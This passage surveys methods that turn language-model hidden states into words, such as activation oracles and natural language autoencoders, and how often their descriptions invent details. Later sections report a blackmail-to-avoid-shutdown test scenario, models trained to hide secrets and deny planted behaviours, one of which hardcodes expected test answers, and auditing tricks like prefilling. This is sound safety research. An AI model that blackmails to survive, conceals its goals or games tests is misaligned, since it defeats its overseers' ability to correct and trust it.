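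This is harder because the tests with a knowledgeable target used only 40 people whom the verbalizer had not learned about. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, the probability of getting at least 8 out of 40 (a score of 0.20) is about 4%. If 15% of the wider population share the most common value, always naming it reaches that score about 24% of the time. A score of 0.12 for country is therefore no evidence of knowledge. The 0.45 for food is too high for random guessing, but always naming the same food could produce it if nearly half of the people shared that favourite.

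Patchscopes was even more likely to be right by chance, because a correct answer at any reading layer counted. Three independent guesses among ten values include the right one 27% of the time, and seven include it 52% of the time. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50 on a target model with no knowledge of the people, so the equivalent of three to seven guesses would be enough to explain its scores.

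The verbalizer's own memory also explains the scores poorly. Before its LatentQA training, it could name the favourite sport of 97% of the people it had learned about, but as a decoder reading states from ordinary Llama, it scored 0.26 for sport. The paper says that the verbalizer knew the names in this test, but doesn't say whether they came from the 160 people in its training set or the other 40. If they came from the 160, it reported little of what it had learned about their sports. If they came from the 40, it had learned no facts about them, so it could only guess.

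Comparing the results for the two targets is more informative than comparing them with zero. The decoder averaged 0.24 when the target model knew the people and 0.27 when it didn't, and Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37. Each method scored almost the same whether or not the target had learned the facts. This supports Li and colleagues' broader claim that the answers do not track the target model's knowledge, but doesn't show that they come from the verbalizer's knowledge. The linear probe did no better, at 0.25, so the states may have held little accessible information about these attributes. But a probe trained on only 160 people to distinguish ten values is weak, so its low score doesn't establish this.

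In another of their experiments, the state clearly affected the verbalizer's answers. The input listed a shuffled person's attributes and ended with "Their name is". The team inserted the target model's state into the same layer of a verbalizer that had learned only the original pairings. The verbalizer gave part of the right name 14% of the time at layer 31, up from 3% at layer 20. It never gave any part of the right name when the state came from a target model that hadn't learned the shuffled pairings.

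The verbalizer could not have obtained these names from its own knowledge. But Li and colleagues point out that the target model was already about to produce the first name, and that a closely related model can complete that step. Anyone could have got the name by letting the target model continue, so the verbalizer read the state successfully but revealed no privileged information.

### Activation oracles on invented people

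The original PersonaQA data is not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version with 100 people and tested activation oracles on it. They trained each oracle on states from the original model and applied it, without further training, to a copy that had learned about the invented people. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the choice of training mixture made no clear difference.

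These results partly answer Li and colleagues. Often only three to five of the 100 people share a value, so always naming one such value would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. An accuracy of 14% suggests that the oracle gets some information from the states. But part of the increase could come from learning to give short, plausible answers that favour common foods and sports. A good control would be to have the same oracle read the same names in the original model, which knows nothing about these people. Any accuracy that remained could not come from the target model's new knowledge.

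Some of the difficulty may come from the target models. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions on the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the states may not represent the facts robustly. On the yes/no version, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than their target models. The oracles had trained on hundreds of thousands of yes/no questions, which may partly explain their advantage.

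Even when an oracle gives a correct answer, asking the target model may be easier. In an informal test, Qwen3-8B gave fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were false. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own claims worked about as well. One example is little evidence of accuracy, but it illustrates why any test of an oracle should include a comparison with prompting.

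### Questions that the text can't easily answer

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an attempt to make reconstructing the text less useful during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a target model's written reasoning into a beginning and an end, then writes a question about the end. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the beginning, but the states recorded there should plausibly contain the answer.

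This encourages the decoder to look for information other than the earlier words. However, the claim that the states contain the answer still rests only on Sonnet's judgment. If a model compares two methods and later chooses the second, the state before the choice may or may not already encode that decision. If it doesn't, the training again rewards a good guess. A decoder can also get better at these questions by learning how reasoning usually continues, much as a tuned lens learns to predict conclusions that the model has not yet reached.

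### Suggestive questions, confidence and silence

Training makes a decoder more reliable than Patchscopes, but the user's wording still affects its answers. Li and colleagues also tried the LatentQA decoder on the New Zealand coin text. It completed "The official currency of x" with the coin itself. When the question added that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder's answer agreed. When the question suggested only that it might be the forint, the answer corrected this and named the New Zealand dollar. The harmless rewordings they tried on Patchscopes lowered the decoder's accuracy by an average of 0.044.

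An oracle also gives an answer when it has little information. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express uncertainty, because they were not trained to do so. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli (2026) compared five ways to estimate how reliable an answer is. The tests used four oracles on models that had learned a secret word, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. If the estimates are well calibrated, answers given 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time.

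If the user can list the possible answers in advance, the best method is to have the oracle score each one. This was more accurate on every oracle and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. For free text, Torrielli found that the best-calibrated estimate came from sampling twenty answers and measuring how well they agreed, after tuning on five known words. Rescaling the oracle's own probability, using a set of known answers for calibration, did as well and needed only one sampled answer.

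These methods help with answers that vary from one sample to the next, but agreement can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time. A decoder that links the name Mohammad Aziz to Pakistan might output that answer in all twenty samples, even if the target model has learned that he is French. If a list of candidates omits the true answer, one of the wrong answers will still score highest.

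As with the Jacobian lens, a concept's absence from the answer is weak evidence that the state lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the state from whether the oracle can put it into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. Such an oracle may give a false negative when asked about one of these concepts, even if it describes other states well.

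### Reconstructing the text before answering

When a decoder answers a question wrongly, the user can't tell whether it failed to read the state or read it correctly and then made a mistake. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from answering. One model reconstructs the source text from the state without seeing any question, and another answers questions from the reconstruction alone. The user can inspect the reconstruction.

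Zhao and colleagues train the first model to reproduce source texts and then refine it by preference training. For each state, the model writes eight reconstructions. A scoring system rates each one on how well it supports answers about the text's main idea and details, and on whether it preserves names and numbers. The model then learns to prefer the higher-rated reconstructions. They call the method AVPO.

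They also reran earlier methods on the same 1,560 test texts, each up to 64 tokens long, using only the hidden state of the last token. These are the scores for states from Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama also doing the reading:

| Method | Main idea | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| SelfIE | 0.108 | 0.132 |
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.422 | 0.527 |
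| UAV, an earlier question-answering decoder | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 |

All the trained decoders did far better than Patchscopes and SelfIE. The LatentQA decoder did somewhat better than the activation oracle, so the oracle's wider training gave it no advantage on this test. AVPO's gains came entirely from preference training.

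Qwen3-32B supplied the ratings during training and also graded the final answers, so part of those gains may come from the model learning to produce answers that Qwen3-32B rates highly. The reconstructions also became more repetitive. After four rounds, repeated four-word sequences made up at least half the text in 28.4% of them, compared with 0.6% before preference training.

Li and colleagues also tested whether one model family can read another's states by training a Ministral decoder on Llama's states. It scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of factual question. Given states from a text about a battalion in Vietnam, it described a new species of butterfly from Australia. They acknowledged that their training may have been inadequate. Zhao and colleagues put a trained adapter between Llama and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and Qwen3 then read Llama's states slightly better than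 Llama did after four rounds (0.624 against 0.608 overall).

Reading text unlike the training data remains difficult. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list generalisation of the learned mapping as one of LatentQA's technical challenges. Activation oracles worked at some layers between those they had been trained on but did much worse on states from the first tenth of the model's layers, though these states may also contain less of the relevant information. Zhao and colleagues tested several decoders on harmful requests and clinical summaries, which none of the decoders had been trained on. AVPO recovered the general intent better than the question-answering decoders, which invented patients' names far more often.

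Users can easily compare a visible reconstruction with the source text, so they can spot an invented name. But the reconstructing model can still fill gaps with familiar details, as with the Emirates Stadium, and the model that answers the questions can still add facts of its own. AVPO is also meant only to recover what the target model read, so even a perfect reconstruction would contain no privileged information.

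## Natural language autoencoders and invented details

Unlike LatentQA and activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder is trained without questions whose answers researchers already know. Its verbalizer describes a hidden state in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt state is close to the original. The descriptions have revealed things nobody had thought to ask about, but they also contain many false details about the text the target model was reading.

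Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. Chalnev independently developed a similar one, the subject of *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

### From a state to a description and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector, and the hidden state replaces the vector of a placeholder token in that prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the state came from. It reads the description, then applies a learned matrix and offset to its own hidden state at the last token to produce the rebuilt state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every hidden state to length 1, so the description doesn't have to convey the state's original length.

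Unmodified copies of the target model fail at this, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer state in place of a token vector and writes nonsense. The first stage is therefore supervised training. The researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, the last of which always had to describe the end of the text. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the state from the summary. After this stage, the pair typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

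Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be processing. The researchers asked for these guesses to prepare the verbalizer for its later task. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning and no summaries. For a hidden state h and a description z, the verbalizer's reward is

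r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the state that the reconstructor builds from the description. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each state, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression, with the original state as its target.

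This reward doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The method therefore also penalises the verbalizer for moving away from its starting point:

objective = average reward − β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the supervised stage)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the supervised stage and this penalty, not the reconstruction goal, keep the descriptions in fluent English. The supervised stage and the penalty also give Claude's original guesses a lasting influence on the result.

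The variance explained grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. On Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Using the method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens of description for each hidden state. This makes it impractical to apply it to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

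### What free text can reveal

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude can complete the couplet with a line that ends in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku 3.5 already considers such rhymes at the end of the first line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same thing in Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model began the second line, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and a humorous rhyme still to come, a connection that a lens's list of words could not have expressed.

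To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference, Δ, to the hidden state at the line break:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the steering strength. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

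Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector might have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt told Opus that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference at a single token of the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector.

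Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief that precedes the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. Because the vector carries the content of the edit, Opus may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the state affects the choice, but it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Opus's behaviour in this test also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

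The language-switching case has better outside support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such transcript, the descriptions suggested that the user's first language was Russian well before "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Opus still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the answer began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

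This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The discovery confirms a hypothesis that came from reading the descriptions, though it doesn't prove that every description was accurate.

It is hard to think of a question that would have led to the same hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because a decoder can guess a plausible answer from the question. The verbalizer receives no such cue about the particular text, but it has learned from Claude's summaries what descriptions usually contain.

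### Why a close copy does not make a description true

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, since nobody can check it directly against the state's content. One natural argument is that accurate reconstruction is a sign that the explanation is true. The reconstructor sees only the description, so a close copy means the words carry information about this particular state, and a false description should lead to a different state.

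A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct a hidden state accurately from a false description, because its reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's own output. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for French texts and (0, 1) for Russian ones, and the verbalizer always labels the French texts Russian and the Russian texts French. The reconstructor learns to turn "Russian" into (1, 0) and "French" into (0, 1). The reconstruction error is then zero and the variance explained is 1, even though every description is false. Šekrst and Geld express this as the difference between identifying a state and describing it.

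Chalnev's system shows a similar gap on real states. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions were enough to pick the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes classified the same states better than the decoder did. Chalnev took the 95.7% result mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, and thought the outputs were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the state.

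A complete swap of meanings is unlikely when training starts from mostly accurate summaries and penalises large changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of a private code in the wording. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. But these changes preserve a description's meaning even when it is false, so this test would not detect a swap like the one above.

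A more realistic way for the argument to fail is that a few accurate words can be enough for most of the reconstruction, even if the rest of the description is wrong. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing a true one harmed reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text did more harm than removing an unrelated false one, so a related falsehood can help. If a text concerns a Korean dynasty, for example, naming the wrong king may still bring the reconstructor closer to the right state than naming none. These effects were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

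A true statement can also go unrewarded because it doesn't improve reconstruction. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely states: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but the remaining two point in opposite directions. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Every other guess of length 1 also has an average error of 2, the same as without a description.

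In general, the smallest average error for states of length 1 is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the states that would receive this description. Two descriptions with the same μ earn the same reward from an ideal reconstructor, even if one rules out far more possibilities.

Although accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is correct, a description can still be right about something that the input text doesn't contain. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared the original versions of models with versions trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference between the two versions' states revealed the word for most of these models.

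### How often the details are false

In the rhyme example, a description of the line break quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appear nowhere in the prompt. To measure how common such confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 version on ordinary texts and had Haiku 4.5 check each claim in the descriptions against the source.

They sorted the claims by how specific they were. For a text about Korean historical records, "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a theme, a mention of a figure named Jungjong is an entity, and a supposed quotation is a detail. The source text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% about entities and 24% about details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, one description of the Korean passage named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

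The researchers also looked at descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read for repeated themes, give little weight to details that appear only once, and confirm anything important by another method.

Checking whether a claim recurs can't reveal an error that the verbalizer makes every time, and the same is true of an oracle's repeated answers. The measured rates also cover only claims about the input. A reader can check the prompt for the white jacket, but has no text to check for what the model planned or believed.

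Lek and colleagues checked the four versions that Anthropic released for open models and found even higher rates. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. This measure is stricter than counting false claims, because a correct statement that the model plans to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the text so far gave no sign of it. But some of the invented details were plainly wrong. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three other names.

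A judge that saw only these same descriptions chose the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. An explanation can therefore convey what a passage is about and where it is heading even when most of the explanation's individual claims are unsupported.

The two teams got different results on whether training increases false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, and they concluded that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage false claims directly. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose. An index combining unsupported claims and writing faults correlated with the variance explained at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both quantities rose during the same training runs, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more invented detail, and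 Lek and colleagues leave that question open. The results could differ because the open models were much smaller than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, or because of how the judges counted claims.

### Starting from false summaries

If the reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, their accuracy may depend on Claude's starting summaries. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing only those summaries in the training setup.

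They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the verbalizer learned to end every description with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about 12% of that stage. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every state uses some of them without helping the reconstructor.

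Next, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries through metaphors, which are harder to separate from the useful content. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end of training, only 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of those referred to Carthage College. Training can therefore remove an irrelevant bias from the summaries.

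In the third experiment, Claude was asked to identify the important features of a text and then write false statements related to them. Another Claude model judged whether the resulting descriptions were true of 1,000 new texts.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | After | Plausible claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
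| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, since nobody knows the full content of the hidden state. The two systems rebuilt the states almost equally well, with scores of 0.70 and 0.68, but one made true claims about eleven times as often as the other. A user who saw only the scores would not have known about this difference. Reinforcement learning made the false descriptions slightly more truthful, but it removed nearly two thirds of the true claims from the ordinary descriptions.

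In the false summaries, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when everything it wrote about them was wrong. These quotes may have given the reconstructor most of what it needed. Lin and Chanin (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the released models write three paragraphs, the first two about the wider context and the last about the token itself. In earlier tests, deleting the last paragraph badly damaged reconstruction, while deleting both of the others had little effect.

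The researchers then trained a version on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries. It explained 0.67 of the variance, close to the full version's 0.70. The experiment was quick, and they have limited confidence in the exact figure, but the result suggests that a high score may depend on a short passage about the current token. The first two paragraphs, which contain the broader claims users are likely to care about, may add little to the score.

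False claims may also have carried information. If Claude invents different details about recipes than about dogs, the reconstructor can learn which details go with which kind of text. The penalty for departing from the starting point could also have helped preserve false claims, because the starting verbalizer had already learned to write them.

These results come from one small and fairly old model, with 20,000 training documents instead of the 100,000 in Anthropic's setup for the same model. Even the ordinary version's descriptions were much less truthful than those from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, which explained less of the variance (0.61). A larger model or more data might reduce the effect of false summaries. Still, the experiment shows that two systems can explain nearly the same share of the variance even when their descriptions differ greatly in truthfulness.

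### Claims about what the model suspects

Anthropic uses the method to study whether Claude suspects that it is being tested, which is especially hard to check. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It chose not to and didn't mention a test, but a description of its hidden state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

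To compare many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description mentioned a test. According to Anthropic, this happened on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations sampled. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

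Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that tracks artificial wording or a benchmark format would respond to the same changes in the prompt. The experiments do not separate these possibilities, because each change affects both how artificial a prompt looks and how likely it is to be a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim to measure belief, and they recommend using the numbers only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

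The method can also miss a suspicion the model states openly. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions indicated awareness in fewer transcripts than Opus's own words did. Sampling only 50 tokens explains part of the gap, but descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion also omitted it.

### Attempts to reduce the inventions

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task to reward partial information. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the hidden state, and has to remove the noise. The reward depends on how much the description helps across a range of noise levels. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might lie halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The reconstructor can then use the word "horizontal" to identify the hidden state as (1, 0), although that word added nothing to the original reward.

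This table gives the percentage of claims that the source didn't support or contradicted:

| Target model | Anthropic's release | Retrained original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 8B | None | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for classifying the source text and choosing its continuation, but at least three in five of their claims still lacked support. During reinforcement learning, the rate of unsupported claims stayed near its level after the supervised stage or fell below it, so much of the invented detail was probably present before reinforcement learning began. As with LatentQA, the supervised stage may encourage guessing, because the hidden state may lack details that Claude saw in the text.

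*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that systems passed the reconstruction test by conveying only the gist or by using private codes, and that training directly on the test didn't make them faithful. It proposes training the target model instead, so that it holds chosen content in a form that a probe can read. After this training, a new verbalizer could state that content truthfully on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. But someone has to choose the content in advance, so this wouldn't help discover something unexpected like the Russian case.

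AVPO, the method by Zhao and colleagues that reconstructs the source text before answering questions, trains on a direct comparison with the source. Its reward for a reconstruction is

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G scores the answers about the main idea, D scores the answers about the details, and A scores how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the source. If the source has four names and numbers in total and the reconstruction has three, two of them correct, then precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and A is their harmonic mean, 0.57. An invented name lowers A, whereas a natural language autoencoder has no term that compares names with the source.

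The name-and-number term mainly kept the match from falling. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the match was 0.232 before preference training, 0.211 after training on G and D alone, and 0.228 after training on all three terms. AVPO's best versions beat the strongest earlier decoder by 17.1 percentage points on main ideas and 9.3 on details.

The clearest test of invented details used 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, each with a patient's name, age and sex. The last row shows a model that answered without any information about the patient.

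| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Activation oracle | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| AVPO after preference training | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| No information | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

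AVPO probably invented so few names because it separates reading from answering. A decoder asked directly for a patient's name tends to supply one, while AVPO's second model can detect that the reconstruction contains no name. Preference training doesn't explain the low rate of invented names, which was already 0.06 before that training. AVPO almost never recovered the right name, so most of the improvement comes from leaving names out.

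Preference training also made AVPO worse at recovering some facts. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell to 0.70, no better than answering without any information, and accuracy on age fell from 0.49 to 0.27. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward rarely emphasised such attributes. They did not include a natural language autoencoder in their comparison, so their results don't show which of the two methods invents less.

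## Tests on models whose hidden content is known

Nobody can check whether a description of what Claude believed about the blackmail scenario is right, because nobody can look up the belief itself. To have a known answer to check against, researchers train a model to hold something they have chosen, such as a secret word or a concealed goal, and then test whether a readout reveals it. Questions with a known intermediate step also provide such an answer, without extra training.

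Researchers know what they trained a model to learn, but not which of its hidden states contain that information. For example, a model that keeps a word secret may refuse a question about the word without retrieving it. A readout that doesn't find the word in those states is correct, but the test counts the result as a miss. Successes can also mislead, because an auditor who has the readout may still guess the secret from the model's replies. A fair test therefore also needs an auditor who sees only the replies, for comparison.

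### Secrets that a model uses but won't reveal

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of secret-keeping model. One version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never writes it. Another answers questions as though the user were a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but does not reveal what the instruction means.

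The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets. When they asked the first model for hints about any word it liked, for example, it consistently chose the secret one. A smaller language model then played the auditor. It saw one prompt and reply, plus the output of one readout, and had one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the encoded instruction. To choose which sparse autoencoder features to show it, the researchers used the score

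score = average strength at the chosen positions × log(1 / d)

where d is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on one token in a thousand gets a weight of 6.9, and one active on half of all tokens gets 0.7. Features that would appear on almost any text therefore drop down the list.

On ordinary prompts, both the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder significantly raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same readouts applied to the original model, which had no secret, either did not help the auditor or made it less successful. The one exception was the encoded instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode. This control, which the tests of activation oracles on invented people lacked, shows that the useful information came from what training had added to the model.

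Lists of tokens helped more than written labels for features, but a single word reveals most of these secrets, which favors token lists. Some lists also misled the auditor. Comparing the state directly with the model's token vectors, a method closely related to the logit lens, sometimes produced words for both genders.

The researchers also asked the models for their secrets directly, and the best methods in this test used the models' text rather than their hidden states. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Both methods exposed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder also improved on using the reply alone, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is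 because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so only some of the hidden states contain it.

No method recovered the secret word well when the auditor asked for it directly. Training had strongly suppressed that one English token, and prefilling did notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, half by having them imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour and the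 rest with KTO, a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times. These are average success rates over all 56 models:

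| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5 |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools need no access to hidden states. Their advantage came from the helper, because agents used the same techniques poorly on their own. For example, agents given plain text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of runs.

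The readouts covered hidden states from 50 generic prompts, whereas the agent could give the helper a hint about what to look for. The comparison therefore shows only how useful these tools were to this agent. A readout might be more useful if the agent could choose the prompts.

How much the readouts helped depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour. The study averages the results of five tools that use hidden states: the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. On models that had learned from documents and been trained less strongly not to confess, these tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for text completion with a helper. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%.

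The five tools scored about the same as chat, around 34%, on models that learned from conversations with the same milder training. They scored 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than chat on models with the stronger training. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the best of the five, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoder helped little on any kind of model.

Even the gain on document-trained models may be somewhat inflated, because Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models that also count towards the final results. All 12 had the milder training. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

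Some models gave answers sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the topic was a specific law. On the document-trained version with milder training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government, and 14 with an activation oracle. Prefilling and text completion, each with a helper, both succeeded in 15, so the gains over chat alone are not a clear case for reading hidden states.

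### Suggesting a hypothesis and confirming one

AuditBench mainly tests readouts as a source of hypotheses. The agent can question the model about anything a tool turns up, so a false lead wastes time but doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. Suppose a tool gives 20 leads, one of them true, and checking each takes 2,500 tokens. The agent can then check only ten leads with its 25,000 tokens, and if it checks them in random order, it reaches the true one only half the time.

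Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as chat-only agents did. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which chat-only agents almost never raised.

Agents can also fail to follow up on a correct clue. One hidden behaviour was writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover it.

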